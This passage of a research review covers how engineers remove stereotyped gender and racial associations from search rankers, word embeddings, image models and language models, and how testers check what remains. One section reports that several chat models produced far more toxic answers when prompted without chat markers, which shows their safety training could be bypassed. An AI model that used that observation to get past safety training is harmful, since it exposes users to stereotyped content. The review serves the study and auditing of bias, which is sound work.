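Unlike a repair tied to one phrase, re-ranking could apply the same correction to "CEO" and "CEO United States". But to do this automatically, the engine must recognise that both queries name an occupation and find a baseline for that occupation. An unusual job title or a query in another language might not trigger the re-ranker.

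Re-ranking does not change the associations in the model that scores the images. In the ten-image example, the model still gives the first four men higher scores than any of the women, so the original order would return if engineers switched off the re-ranker or used the same scores in another product without it. Similarly, a query classifier does not remove the links, clicks or similarity of meaning that connect an explicit page to "lesbienne". If the classifier misjudges a longer query, those signals can put the page back at the top.

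## Removing an association from a trained model

To correct the scoring model rather than the results, engineers can remove words from the model's input, alter its embeddings or train it differently.

### Removing words from the input

Amazon tried the simplest method on an experimental recruiting tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the company built 500 models for different job functions and locations, each trained to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. Most of the résumés had come from men, and the models marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two women's colleges.

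Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but people familiar with the project told Dastin that the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. One of them said that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Such verbs could act as proxies for gender, and a small team can hardly check 50,000 terms for others like them. However, the article does not say whether the models relied on the verbs more after the edit.

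Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by De-Arteaga and co-authors, who trained classifiers to predict people's professions from their online biographies. The classifiers identified the profession correctly more often for women than for men in professions with many women, and less often in professions with few. When De-Arteaga's team removed names and pronouns, this gap still had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in each profession. In Ravfogel's version, which left those words in, the correlation was about 0.90. The rest of the text evidently carried much of the same information about gender.

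Removing words has also failed in a ranker. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, mention a pilot study in which they deleted gendered words from both queries and passages, but the ranked lists were no fairer.

### Projecting out a gender direction

Changing the embeddings can affect words that nobody thought to delete. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed how bias in embeddings can affect search rankings, using the example of a search for a computer science student at a particular university. If two students' pages differ only in the names "John" and "Mary", embeddings that place computing terms closer to male names will help John's page rank higher.

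Their main method has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction, g, from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", as for the stereotype measure GSR.
2. List the words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister", and treat all others as neutral. The researchers found 218 gendered words using a dictionary, then trained a classifier that expanded the list to 6,449 out of three million.
3. Remove the gender direction from the embedding of each neutral word, w, and restore its length to 1: w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖. Here w·g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the double bars stand for length.
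4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along the gender direction, by equal amounts on either side.

In a two-dimensional example, let g be (1, 0), "woman" (0.6, 0.8), "man" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0.28, 0.96). The similarity of "nurse" is 0.94 to "woman" and 0.60 to "man". Subtracting 0.28 × (1, 0) from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.96), and restoring the length to 1 gives (0, 1). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.8 to both words.

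The method guarantees this equality for every neutral word and every adjusted pair. A system that averages word embeddings would therefore give "woman patient" and "man patient" the same score for the query "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues had word embeddings complete analogies that began with "she" and "he". Crowdworkers judged 19 percent of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6 percent after it. The original embeddings paired a male doctor with a female nurse, while the corrected ones paired "doctor" with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

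### What remained after projection

The guarantee covers a neutral word's similarity to "woman" and "man", but not its similarity to other neutral words. Suppose the example has a third number, and the corrected embeddings are (0, 0.8, 0.6) for "nurse", (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "softball" and (0, 0.6, −0.8) for "football". "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 to "softball" and 0 to "football". A search for "nurse" would still rank a profile that mentions softball above one that mentions football, which would tend to favour women in the United States.

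Bolukbasi's team recognised this problem and called it indirect bias. In the original embeddings, the five occupations most strongly associated with "softball" as opposed to "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "bookkeeper". After the correction, "receptionist" and "waitress" left the top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed. The team had no independent way to tell how much of a similarity like this came from gender.

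Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, investigated how much remained. They tested Bolukbasi's embeddings and those of Zhao and co-authors, who had trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in one number, which users could then discard. Gonen and Goldberg recorded how far each word originally leaned towards "he" or "she", excluded words that were gendered by definition, and checked whether they could recover the lean from the corrected embeddings:

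| Test | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: before | Zhao: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping matches the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a word's lean and its neighbours' | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

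In the first test, software sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups, without any gender labels. Random sorting would match the original lean about half the time. In the second test, a classifier learned from 1,000 strongly leaning words and predicted the lean of another 4,000. The last two tests counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

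They also ran three versions of the word-embedding association test on both sets of embeddings. Female names were still closer than male names to words about family and the arts, and male names were still closer to words about careers, mathematics and science. All six results were statistically significant.

The first two tests probably exaggerate how much stereotyping remained, because they used the most strongly gendered words. The female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding should place near each other. The profession results, which are more relevant to search, show that "nurse" could lose its direct link to "woman" and still remain near other occupations that people associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg did not test a search engine, so their study shows that the information was available to a ranker but not how much a ranker would use it.

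### Erasing everything a linear classifier can find

Removing a single direction chosen from word pairs leaves other traces of gender. Ravfogel's team designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to find those traces automatically. It trains a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, and removes the direction the classifier used. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

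After the researchers applied 35 rounds of INLP to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. When they removed only ten directions, accuracy fell to 54.4 percent if the directions were learned and 80.7 percent if they came from word pairs. INLP also broke up the two groups that Gonen and Goldberg had found, and the three tests with names no longer gave significant results. But the correlation between a profession's lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

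A small neural network could still recover gender from the erased embeddings with 85 percent accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so a tester who tried only that type would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with one formula. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers trained with standard methods cannot detect a group if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. The formula makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings:

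r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x. With two groups, it removes only one dimension. When the researchers erased 18 grammatical categories, their formula removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some information about the categories.

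*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection removing the difference between the group averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. However, INLP did better on the association test.

A nonlinear classifier can still tell women from men when the two groups' embeddings have the same average. Suppose one number in an embedding is 1 for half the women, −1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Both groups average 0. A linear classifier gains nothing by giving this number a positive weight, because that would help with half the women and hurt equally with the other half. A neural network can learn that any value far from 0 means "woman" and identify everyone correctly.

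Some researchers have tried to remove nonlinear information as well. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeatedly trains a neural network to predict the group and uses that network to decide how to move each embedding. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a group from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose.

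### Erasure within an occupation

Linear erasure is still useful for search, because some dense retrievers score a document by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, with the query's numbers as the weights. If men's and women's profiles have the same average embedding, they will therefore have the same average score for every query. But a search for "nurse" mainly compares nurses with each other, and making the averages equal across a whole collection can make that comparison less fair.

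Suppose a collection has 100 women, of whom 90 are nurses and 10 are surgeons, and 100 men, of whom 10 are nurses and 90 are surgeons. A retriever scores every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0 for the query "nurse". It treats male and female nurses identically, but women average 0.9 and men 0.1. One way to equalise the averages without changing the difference between the two professions is to add 0.4 to every man's score and subtract 0.4 from every woman's:

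| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Men, before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Women, after erasure | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Men, after erasure | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All ten male nurses now rank above all 90 female nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. When gender and profession are associated, the average embeddings for men and women cannot be equal both overall and within each profession if a linear classifier can still use the embeddings to tell professions apart.

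This may help explain why the LEACE paper lost about two-thirds of its improvement when a classifier was retrained. Erasing gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies reduced the gap between men and women in how reliably the classifier identified each profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Retraining it on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158. Ravfogel's team instead erased gender among members of one profession at a time, which cut a similar gap from 0.184 to 0.095 but lowered accuracy more, from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

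He and colleagues adapted the LEACE formula to equalise averages within each category. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. A classifier's score was how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while the adapted version reduced it only to 0.865. With either method, other classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring about 0.77.

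The same researchers applied ordinary LEACE to photographs of celebrities' faces, using four image models that included CLIP and SigLIP, both common in image search. For 85 pairs of attributes, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the images used for the erasure and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. Small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90. For CLIP, they used embeddings from just before the step that makes images comparable with text, so the scores may differ for the embeddings a search engine would compare.

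### Training a ranker against an adversary

Adversarial training is meant to stop a ranker from using the association as it learns, whereas erasure edits a model that has already learned it. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from the ranker's internal representation of a query and passage. The ranker is trained to judge relevance while making the adversary fail. Because the adversary can be nonlinear, this method can in principle remove information that INLP and LEACE leave behind.

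Rekabsaz and colleagues trained BERT rankers this way and called the result AdvBert. They tested it on queries for which human annotators thought gender balance mattered, such as "how important is a governor?". With an ordinary BERT ranker, a passage that called the governor "he" ranked second. AdvBert moved it to eighth and kept two passages without gendered words in the top three.

Their fairness measure scores a passage 1 if it has few or no gendered words or equal numbers for each gender, and 0 if all of its gendered words refer to one gender. It gives more weight to passages ranked higher, then divides the weighted total by the highest total that any ordering of the candidates could achieve. If the second of three passages scores 0 and the others score 1, the list gets (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.13, or 0.70. This assumes that at least three candidates score 1, which makes the highest possible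 total 2.13.

The researchers also calculated the average fairness of all possible orderings of the same passages, to separate the ranker's effect from the collection's. On MS MARCO, every ranker they tested was less fair than this average. AdvBert was significantly fairer than BERT, and they could choose a version of it with no significant loss of relevance. AdvBert also improved on BERT on a second set of queries, where the results were already close to the maximum fairness score.

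This is the most direct evidence that retraining a ranker can reduce gender bias with little loss of relevance. But the measure treats a passage about a male governor like one about a female governor, so it measures one-sidedness rather than stereotyping. A ranker could also improve its score by favouring passages that mention no people. Like other counts of gendered words, the measure would not show whether AdvBert still responded to proxies.

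A model can retain information about an attribute even when the adversary used in training can no longer detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which new classifiers of the same design as the adversary could often still extract the attribute after adversarial training. A tester should therefore train a new classifier on the finished ranker instead of relying on the adversary's failure to detect the attribute.

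### Correcting image search models

In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral*, Wang, Liu and Wang tested two kinds of image search model. SCAN is trained on a particular collection of captioned photographs, while CLIP is pretrained on a vast number of images and texts from the internet. The researchers removed any mention of gender from photograph captions, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet", and used the captions as queries. Both models returned more pictures of men than of women.

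The researchers corrected SCAN by changing how it was trained. The model learns by comparing the right image for a caption with wrong ones, and most of the wrong ones show men because most images in the collection do. For gender-neutral captions, the researchers drew the wrong image from pictures of men half the time and from pictures of women the other half. They didn't change the sampling for other captions, so that the model could still answer queries that specify a gender.

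CLIP would have been too expensive to retrain, so researchers edited its embeddings. They measured how much each of the 500 dimensions revealed about the gender of the people in an image, and deleted the 100 most revealing ones from both images and queries.

The table shows the results for the top ten images. Bias is the number of images showing only men minus the number showing only women, divided by their total, and averaged over queries. Recall is the share of queries for which the original photograph appeared in the top ten.

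| Collection | Model | Bias before | Bias after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | SCAN, balanced sampling | 0.396 | 0.354 | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| Flickr30K | CLIP, dimensions removed | 0.359 | 0.295 | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| MS-COCO (5,000 images) | SCAN, balanced sampling | 0.248 | 0.229 | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| MS-COCO (5,000 images) | CLIP, dimensions removed | 0.213 | 0.161 | 64.7% | 62.0% |

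Both methods reduced bias, but most of it remained. On Flickr30K, men's share of the pictures showing a single gender fell from about 70 to 68 percent for SCAN and from 68 to 65 percent for CLIP. Relevance fell more at the very top of the list. SCAN put the right image first for 41.4 percent of Flickr30K queries before the correction and 35.8 percent afterwards.

Stronger corrections reduce recall more. When the researchers used balanced sampling throughout SCAN's image search training on Flickr30K, bias fell by 22.5 percent and recall by 10.9 percent. On a smaller MS-COCO test set, removing 400 of CLIP's dimensions instead of 100 reduced recall from 86.0 to 34.2 percent.

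Part of the remaining bias comes from the test. Each query began as the caption of one photograph, so a perfect model would rank that photograph first. If most of the photographs show men, most of the first results would too. Lower measured bias could therefore mean that a model had lost a stereotype, or that it had become worse at finding the right picture.

Wang, Liu and Wang avoided this problem in a further test that used the occupation images Kay's team had collected. They compared CLIP's similarity scores between each occupation's name and its pictures of men and of women. Across 100 occupations, removing 100 dimensions reduced the average difference from 0.0111 to 0.0064. The difference for "chemist" almost disappeared, but the correction made "doctor" and "police officer" worse, increasing their differences from 0.002 or less to 0.008 or more, in favour of women.

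### Retrievers and language models since 2025

Recent work on dense retrievers suggests that where engineers intervene affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues traced the gender signal to a retriever's input embeddings and a few late attention heads, and tried steering the model by adjusting its internal values at each of these points. Steering the embeddings reduced score differences between versions of a document indiscriminately. Steering the attention heads pushed the scores in one direction, which risks replacing a preference for one gender with a preference for the other.

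Kim and colleagues changed the gender bias of GTE-base, a dense retriever with 109 million parameters, by training it further, projecting its embeddings or sampling its results. To balance a language model's answers, they usually had to make the retriever favour women. A company that used this approach would need to readjust the retriever whenever it switched language models. If another product used the same retriever without a language model, its results would be skewed towards women.

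*CatRAG* (2026) proposes correcting the language model and the documents together. Its projection keeps the directions in which occupations differ a lot and demographic groups differ little. For example, a direction along which nurses and surgeons differ by 4 and men and women differ by 1 scores higher than one where both differences are 4. The system also retrieves a few passages that contradict the stereotype. It is designed for answering questions, so it would not by itself correct a ranked list.

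Most of these methods target gender alone. No published work appears to demonstrate a retrieval model losing its stereotyped associations for several kinds of group at once. Linear erasure could in theory cover several kinds, because the LEACE formula accepts any number of categories, including combinations such as Black women. But it would need enough labelled examples of each combination and would still leave nonlinear information about group membership.

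The closest evidence comes from a general language model, Llama 3 8B. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested whether instructions could stop the model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers. One approach, based on causal reasoning, made no significant difference for any group. Another, which asked the model to reconsider its answers, reduced bias for nationality and physical appearance, did nothing for age, religion or socio-economic status, and increased it for sexual orientation. Instructions are appealing for correcting a language model that ranks results because they need no retraining, but these findings give little reason to expect them to work equally for every group.

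Another approach does not require anyone to name the groups. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the visual patterns an image classifier relies on when it makes mistakes, then suppresses them without retraining the classifier. One classifier identified whether people in photographs had blond hair, and had learned to use gender as a clue. Suppressing the patterns raised accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points for the group on which it had been least accurate. The patterns matched the gender labels only loosely, so the method may find proxies that a list of groups would miss, but it is not guaranteed to remove a particular association. The researchers did not test it on a ranking system.

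### Choosing between data, training and representation

The choice depends partly on what the engineers control. A company can use balanced sampling or adversarial training only if it trains its own ranker and has group labels for its training data. A company that uses someone else's pretrained model can usually edit only the embeddings. Editing them also takes the least compute, because engineers can apply a formula such as LEACE to embeddings already stored in the index without running the model again.

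Whether linear erasure is suitable also depends on what uses the embeddings afterwards. It suits a retriever that ranks by weighted sums, provided the engineers equalise men and women within each occupation. It is a poor choice for a neural ranker, which can use the nonlinear traces that remain. In the biography experiment, retraining even a linear classifier brought back much of the gap, so any later component that learns from relevance judgements or clicks could do the same. In these cases, correcting the ranker's own training is more likely to last.

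Engineers should start at the source of the association if they can find it. Balancing the ranking data would address a stereotype that the ranker learned from clicks. It would do much less for a stereotype that came from pretraining and concerns a word missing from the ranking data, as "lesbienne" might be. Editing the embedding would affect that word, as long as the examples used to find the gender or sexual direction resembled it.

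Finally, some users want the information that a correction removes. Someone who searches for "male nurse" needs a model that can tell men from women. Balanced sampling preserves this ability because it applies only to queries that do not mention gender, whereas erasing gender from every embedding removes it. A search engine could store both the original and the corrected embeddings and use the corrected ones only when a query does not mention gender, but every search would then depend on a classifier choosing the right version.

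## Testing which associations remain after a correction

When a company announces that it has corrected a stereotyped association, it may mean that one query now returns better results, or that the association no longer affects anything its system does. Anyone can check the first claim in minutes, but no test can prove the second because nobody can try every query. Testers can still look in the places where associations have remained after earlier corrections.

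### A test plan

The plan below uses the example of a claim that an image search engine no longer associates "CEO" with men. It starts with the corrected query, then moves to tests less closely related to it.

| Step | Example | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the original query | "CEO", from several places on several days | Women's share is still well below the baseline in some searches |
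| 2. Reword it | "chief executive", "company boss" | The old gender balance returns for a phrase with the same meaning |
| 3. Add context words | "CEO photo", "CEO at desk" | The balance shifts towards men, although the added words have nothing to do with gender |
| 4. Test comparable groups and combinations of groups | "surgeon" and "nurse"; Black women among the pictures of CEOs | Another occupation shows the same kind of exaggeration, or one combination is missing |
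| 5. Test other languages and products | "PDG" (French for "CEO"); the company's AI answers and advertising tools | The association appears in another language or product |
| 6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 after each update | The same queries and some new ones | Results that had improved get worse again |

A failure at step 2 or 3 suggests that the correction depends on the exact wording, although added words can also change which pictures are relevant, as adding "United States" to "CEO" may have done. A failure at step 4 or 5 is evidence against a claim that the whole system was corrected, but not against a claim that one word was corrected in one product. Google's Keyword Planner would have failed step 5 in 2020, when it still linked "Black girls" with pornography.

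An occasional failure takes many searches to notice. In the earlier example, where an AI answer was harmful 30 percent of the time, nine clean results were enough, but for a result that appears 5 percent of the time, it takes 59 clean results to reach the same confidence.

When a list of queries is long, some may fail by chance. Testers should therefore decide in advance what counts as a failure and test any failed query again on fresh results. They should also keep some queries unpublished, because a company can adjust its system to pass a list it has seen.

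### Missed associations and worsened ones

A residual association may be one that the correction never reached, or one that the correction made worse. Testing only after the correction cannot tell these apart. Suppose a tester scores the gender bias of four queries before and after engineers correct "CEO", and also scores an uncorrected copy of the engine on the second date:

| Query | Before | After | Uncorrected copy | Likely explanation |
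|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 30 | 5 | 30 | The correction worked |
| Surgeon | 25 | 25 | 25 | The correction missed it |
| Nurse | 10 | 25 | 10 | The correction made it worse |
| Plumber | 10 | 25 | 25 | Something else changed, such as the pictures on the web |

After the correction, the last three queries all score 25, but they need different repairs. Engineers could extend the correction to "surgeon". Doing the same for "nurse" might increase the harm, so they would first have to find out why its score rose. Outsiders have no uncorrected copy of the system, but they can track results for queries that the correction should not affect and see whether those change too.

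### Combinations of groups

Because re-ranking for gender and race separately can leave out a combination of the two, a tester who checks only the totals may miss the gap. Suppose that in some country 40 percent of chief executives are women and 30 percent are Black, and that all the others are white. A search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 0 | 30 |
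| White | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both totals match the baseline exactly, but there are no Black women. If race and gender were unrelated among the country's chief executives, there should be 12.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women from a population split evenly by race and by gender. It looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper compares this to drawing electoral districts so that they look fair but favour one party.

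Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten attributes produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that when there are too many groups to list, finding a badly treated one is as hard as a learning problem that has no known fast solution in the worst case. But ordinary machine-learning methods often do well on such problems in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them on a dataset with 18 protected attributes and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set of groups.

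For search, a shortage of results is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computation. If a combination makes up 2 percent of the baseline, a random list of 100 pictures will leave it out 13 percent of the time. A tester would need to pool results from many queries before concluding that the engine excludes that combination.

Such gaps also occur outside invented examples. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and co-authors found in 2019 that common corrections, including adversarial training, often balanced each attribute separately but left substantial unfairness towards people with particular combinations of attributes. Those experiments used classifiers, not rankers.

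### The same model used as autocomplete

Step 5 matters more when several products share a language model. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) adapted their earlier method for testing search suggestions. They gave seven chat models, each with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished questions about 171 social groups, such as "Why do" or "How should" followed by the group's name. They then used software to flag toxic answers among each model's 4,176 responses.

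Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Without the markers, a model simply continues the text, as autocomplete does. Leidinger and Rogers tried both formats:

| Model | Toxic answers with chat markers | Toxic answers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 1 | 136 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1 | 106 |
| Sailor 7B | 12 | 148 |
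| Starling 7B | 0 | 155 |
| Zephyr 7B | 6 | 146 |
| Falcon 7B | 162 | 90 |

Without chat markers, toxic answers across the first six models rose from 26 to 839, or from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. Falcon, whose developers had not trained it with the markers, produced fewer toxic answers without them. The most likely explanation for the other six is that their safety training depended partly on the chat format, so the associations were still there when the format changed. The counts are only a rough guide to stereotyping, because the software detected toxicity, and a stereotype, such as that Asian parents are strict, can be expressed politely.

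When prompts included chat markers, adding a safety instruction lowered the number of toxic answers only for Mistral, from 6 to 3. It raised the number from 12 to 60 for Sailor and from 162 to 222 for Falcon. Some refusals seemed to depend on particular words. Several models consistently refused questions containing "gay" but seldom refused those about bisexual or asexual people, a difference that step 2 or 4 would reveal. Llama-2 refused questions about white people most often and questions about Black women less often.

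With chat markers, ethnic groups drew 75 toxic answers, the most of any category, and sexual orientations drew 14. The test covered 49 ethnic groups and ten sexual orientations, so the rates per group were almost the same. Both categories had been among the most heavily moderated in search suggestions. A search company that replaces its suggestions with a language model's therefore cannot assume that its old corrections will carry over.

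### Stereotypes triggered by dialect

A system can also respond to a group that the text never names. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models described people who wrote in African American English and in standard American English. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability that adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" would come next. They tested 12 versions of five models on 2,019 matched pairs of tweets and on unmatched tweets.

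When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave more favourable adjectives than Americans had in any of the comparison surveys, which went back to 1933. But when dialect was the only clue to race, the same models gave less favourable adjectives than people had in any of those surveys. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing does not fully explain it.

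The models' decisions also differed by dialect. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent of the time. In a task closer to ranking candidates, they matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

To see what training on human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the question named African Americans. When only the dialect differed, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. They describe the training as widening the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap did widen, but because the open stereotypes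 improved. The hidden ones are a clear case of an association that the correction missed, although the two models may also have differed in other ways.

The training missed these associations, possibly in part because common human-feedback datasets lack examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training, tend to give lower scores to texts in African American English.

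The pattern persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, short biographies differed only in whether the person's name was associated with a minority or with white people. In another, short texts differed only in dialect. The models answered yes or no to questions about each person. The table shows the average difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points:

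| Question | Black-associated name instead of white-associated name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models favoured Black-associated names for hiring and penalised the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for, and points out that such a system could pass an audit that tested only names and hiring. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare models before and after a correction. The dialect figures for these questions come from only 15 pairs of introductions. The study also found lower ratings for professional tone. These might reflect a convention about formal writing, but that would not explain why 16 of the 19 models rated the speakers as less intelligent.

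Ranking may make the problem worse because it compares candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when a model saw the tweets together than when it rated each alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised gap grew by about 52 percent. The effect was weaker in some other versions of Llama.

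Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two tweets' scores shrank for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and laziness. Most of the side-by-side changes were small, but they are evidence that a correction can worsen the association it targets when the task changes.

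Kondapally's team also found that labelling the dialect of each tweet often increased the bias, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann's 2024 study. But the tests differed, because Hofmann's team asked models what African Americans are like, while Kondapally's labelled the dialect of a text that the model was rating. Safety training may cover direct questions about a group much better than ratings of labelled text.

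In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most models continuing a text in African American English chose standard English more often, but Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63 percent of the time. A pleasant tone does not show that a correction worked. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrote stereotyped content about African Americans in very positive language, which a sentiment test would miss.

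These findings extend step 2 of the plan for a search engine that ranks people. The tester should reword the profiles as well as the query, keeping each person's qualifications the same and changing only the dialect.

### Word associations behind neutral answers

Language models may also give neutral answers to direct questions while keeping associations that would bias their choices. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) adapted the psychological test behind the word-embedding association test. A model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", beside each. The score adds the share of stereotyped choices for each name and subtracts 1, so 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. If a list has seven home words and seven work words, and the model gives Julia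 six of the home words and Ben six of the work words, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.71.

GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. It correctly identified questions that did not contain enough information to answer 98 percent of the time. But when it was asked to write "black" or "white" beside 16 words, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Tests of eight models found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a separate task, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones.

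Some of the scores probably exaggerate racial bias, because "black" and "dark" have negative meanings unrelated to people. The scores were lower for African names, and there was no bias against Asian or Hispanic names. Bai and colleagues also did not test the models before their safety training, so they could not tell whether that training had weakened the associations, left them unchanged or strengthened them.

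Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes on newer models. They compared ordinary answers with answers that followed written reasoning steps:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
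| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning sharply lowered the scores for Claude and appeared to do the same for GPT, though the GPT comparison used two different models. It did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "restore" and pleasant words. This suggests that the models still had their learned associations but avoided the socially sensitive ones when they reasoned. If so, a search company that turned reasoning off to answer faster could bring the stereotypes back, so tests should use the same settings as the product.

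*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that all language models have such associations. The tested models sorted words into pairings such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", then did it again with the genders swapped. A model that has the association should make more mistakes after the swap. In the career test, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, whose drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

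This test has right answers, since a career word always belongs with the pairing that contains "Career". A model that follows instructions well can get them all right and still favour Ben for the office when there is no right answer. Cohen and Kincaid caution that finding no effect does not prove neutrality. GPT-5, which passed this test, was also one of the 19 models that penalised African American English in Törnberg's study.

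### Corrections that change other associations

The most extensive test of harmful spillover is by Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They applied four corrections to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

- Logit steering removes a bias direction from the model's internal values at its second-to-last layer, much as Bolukbasi's team removed a gender direction from word embeddings.
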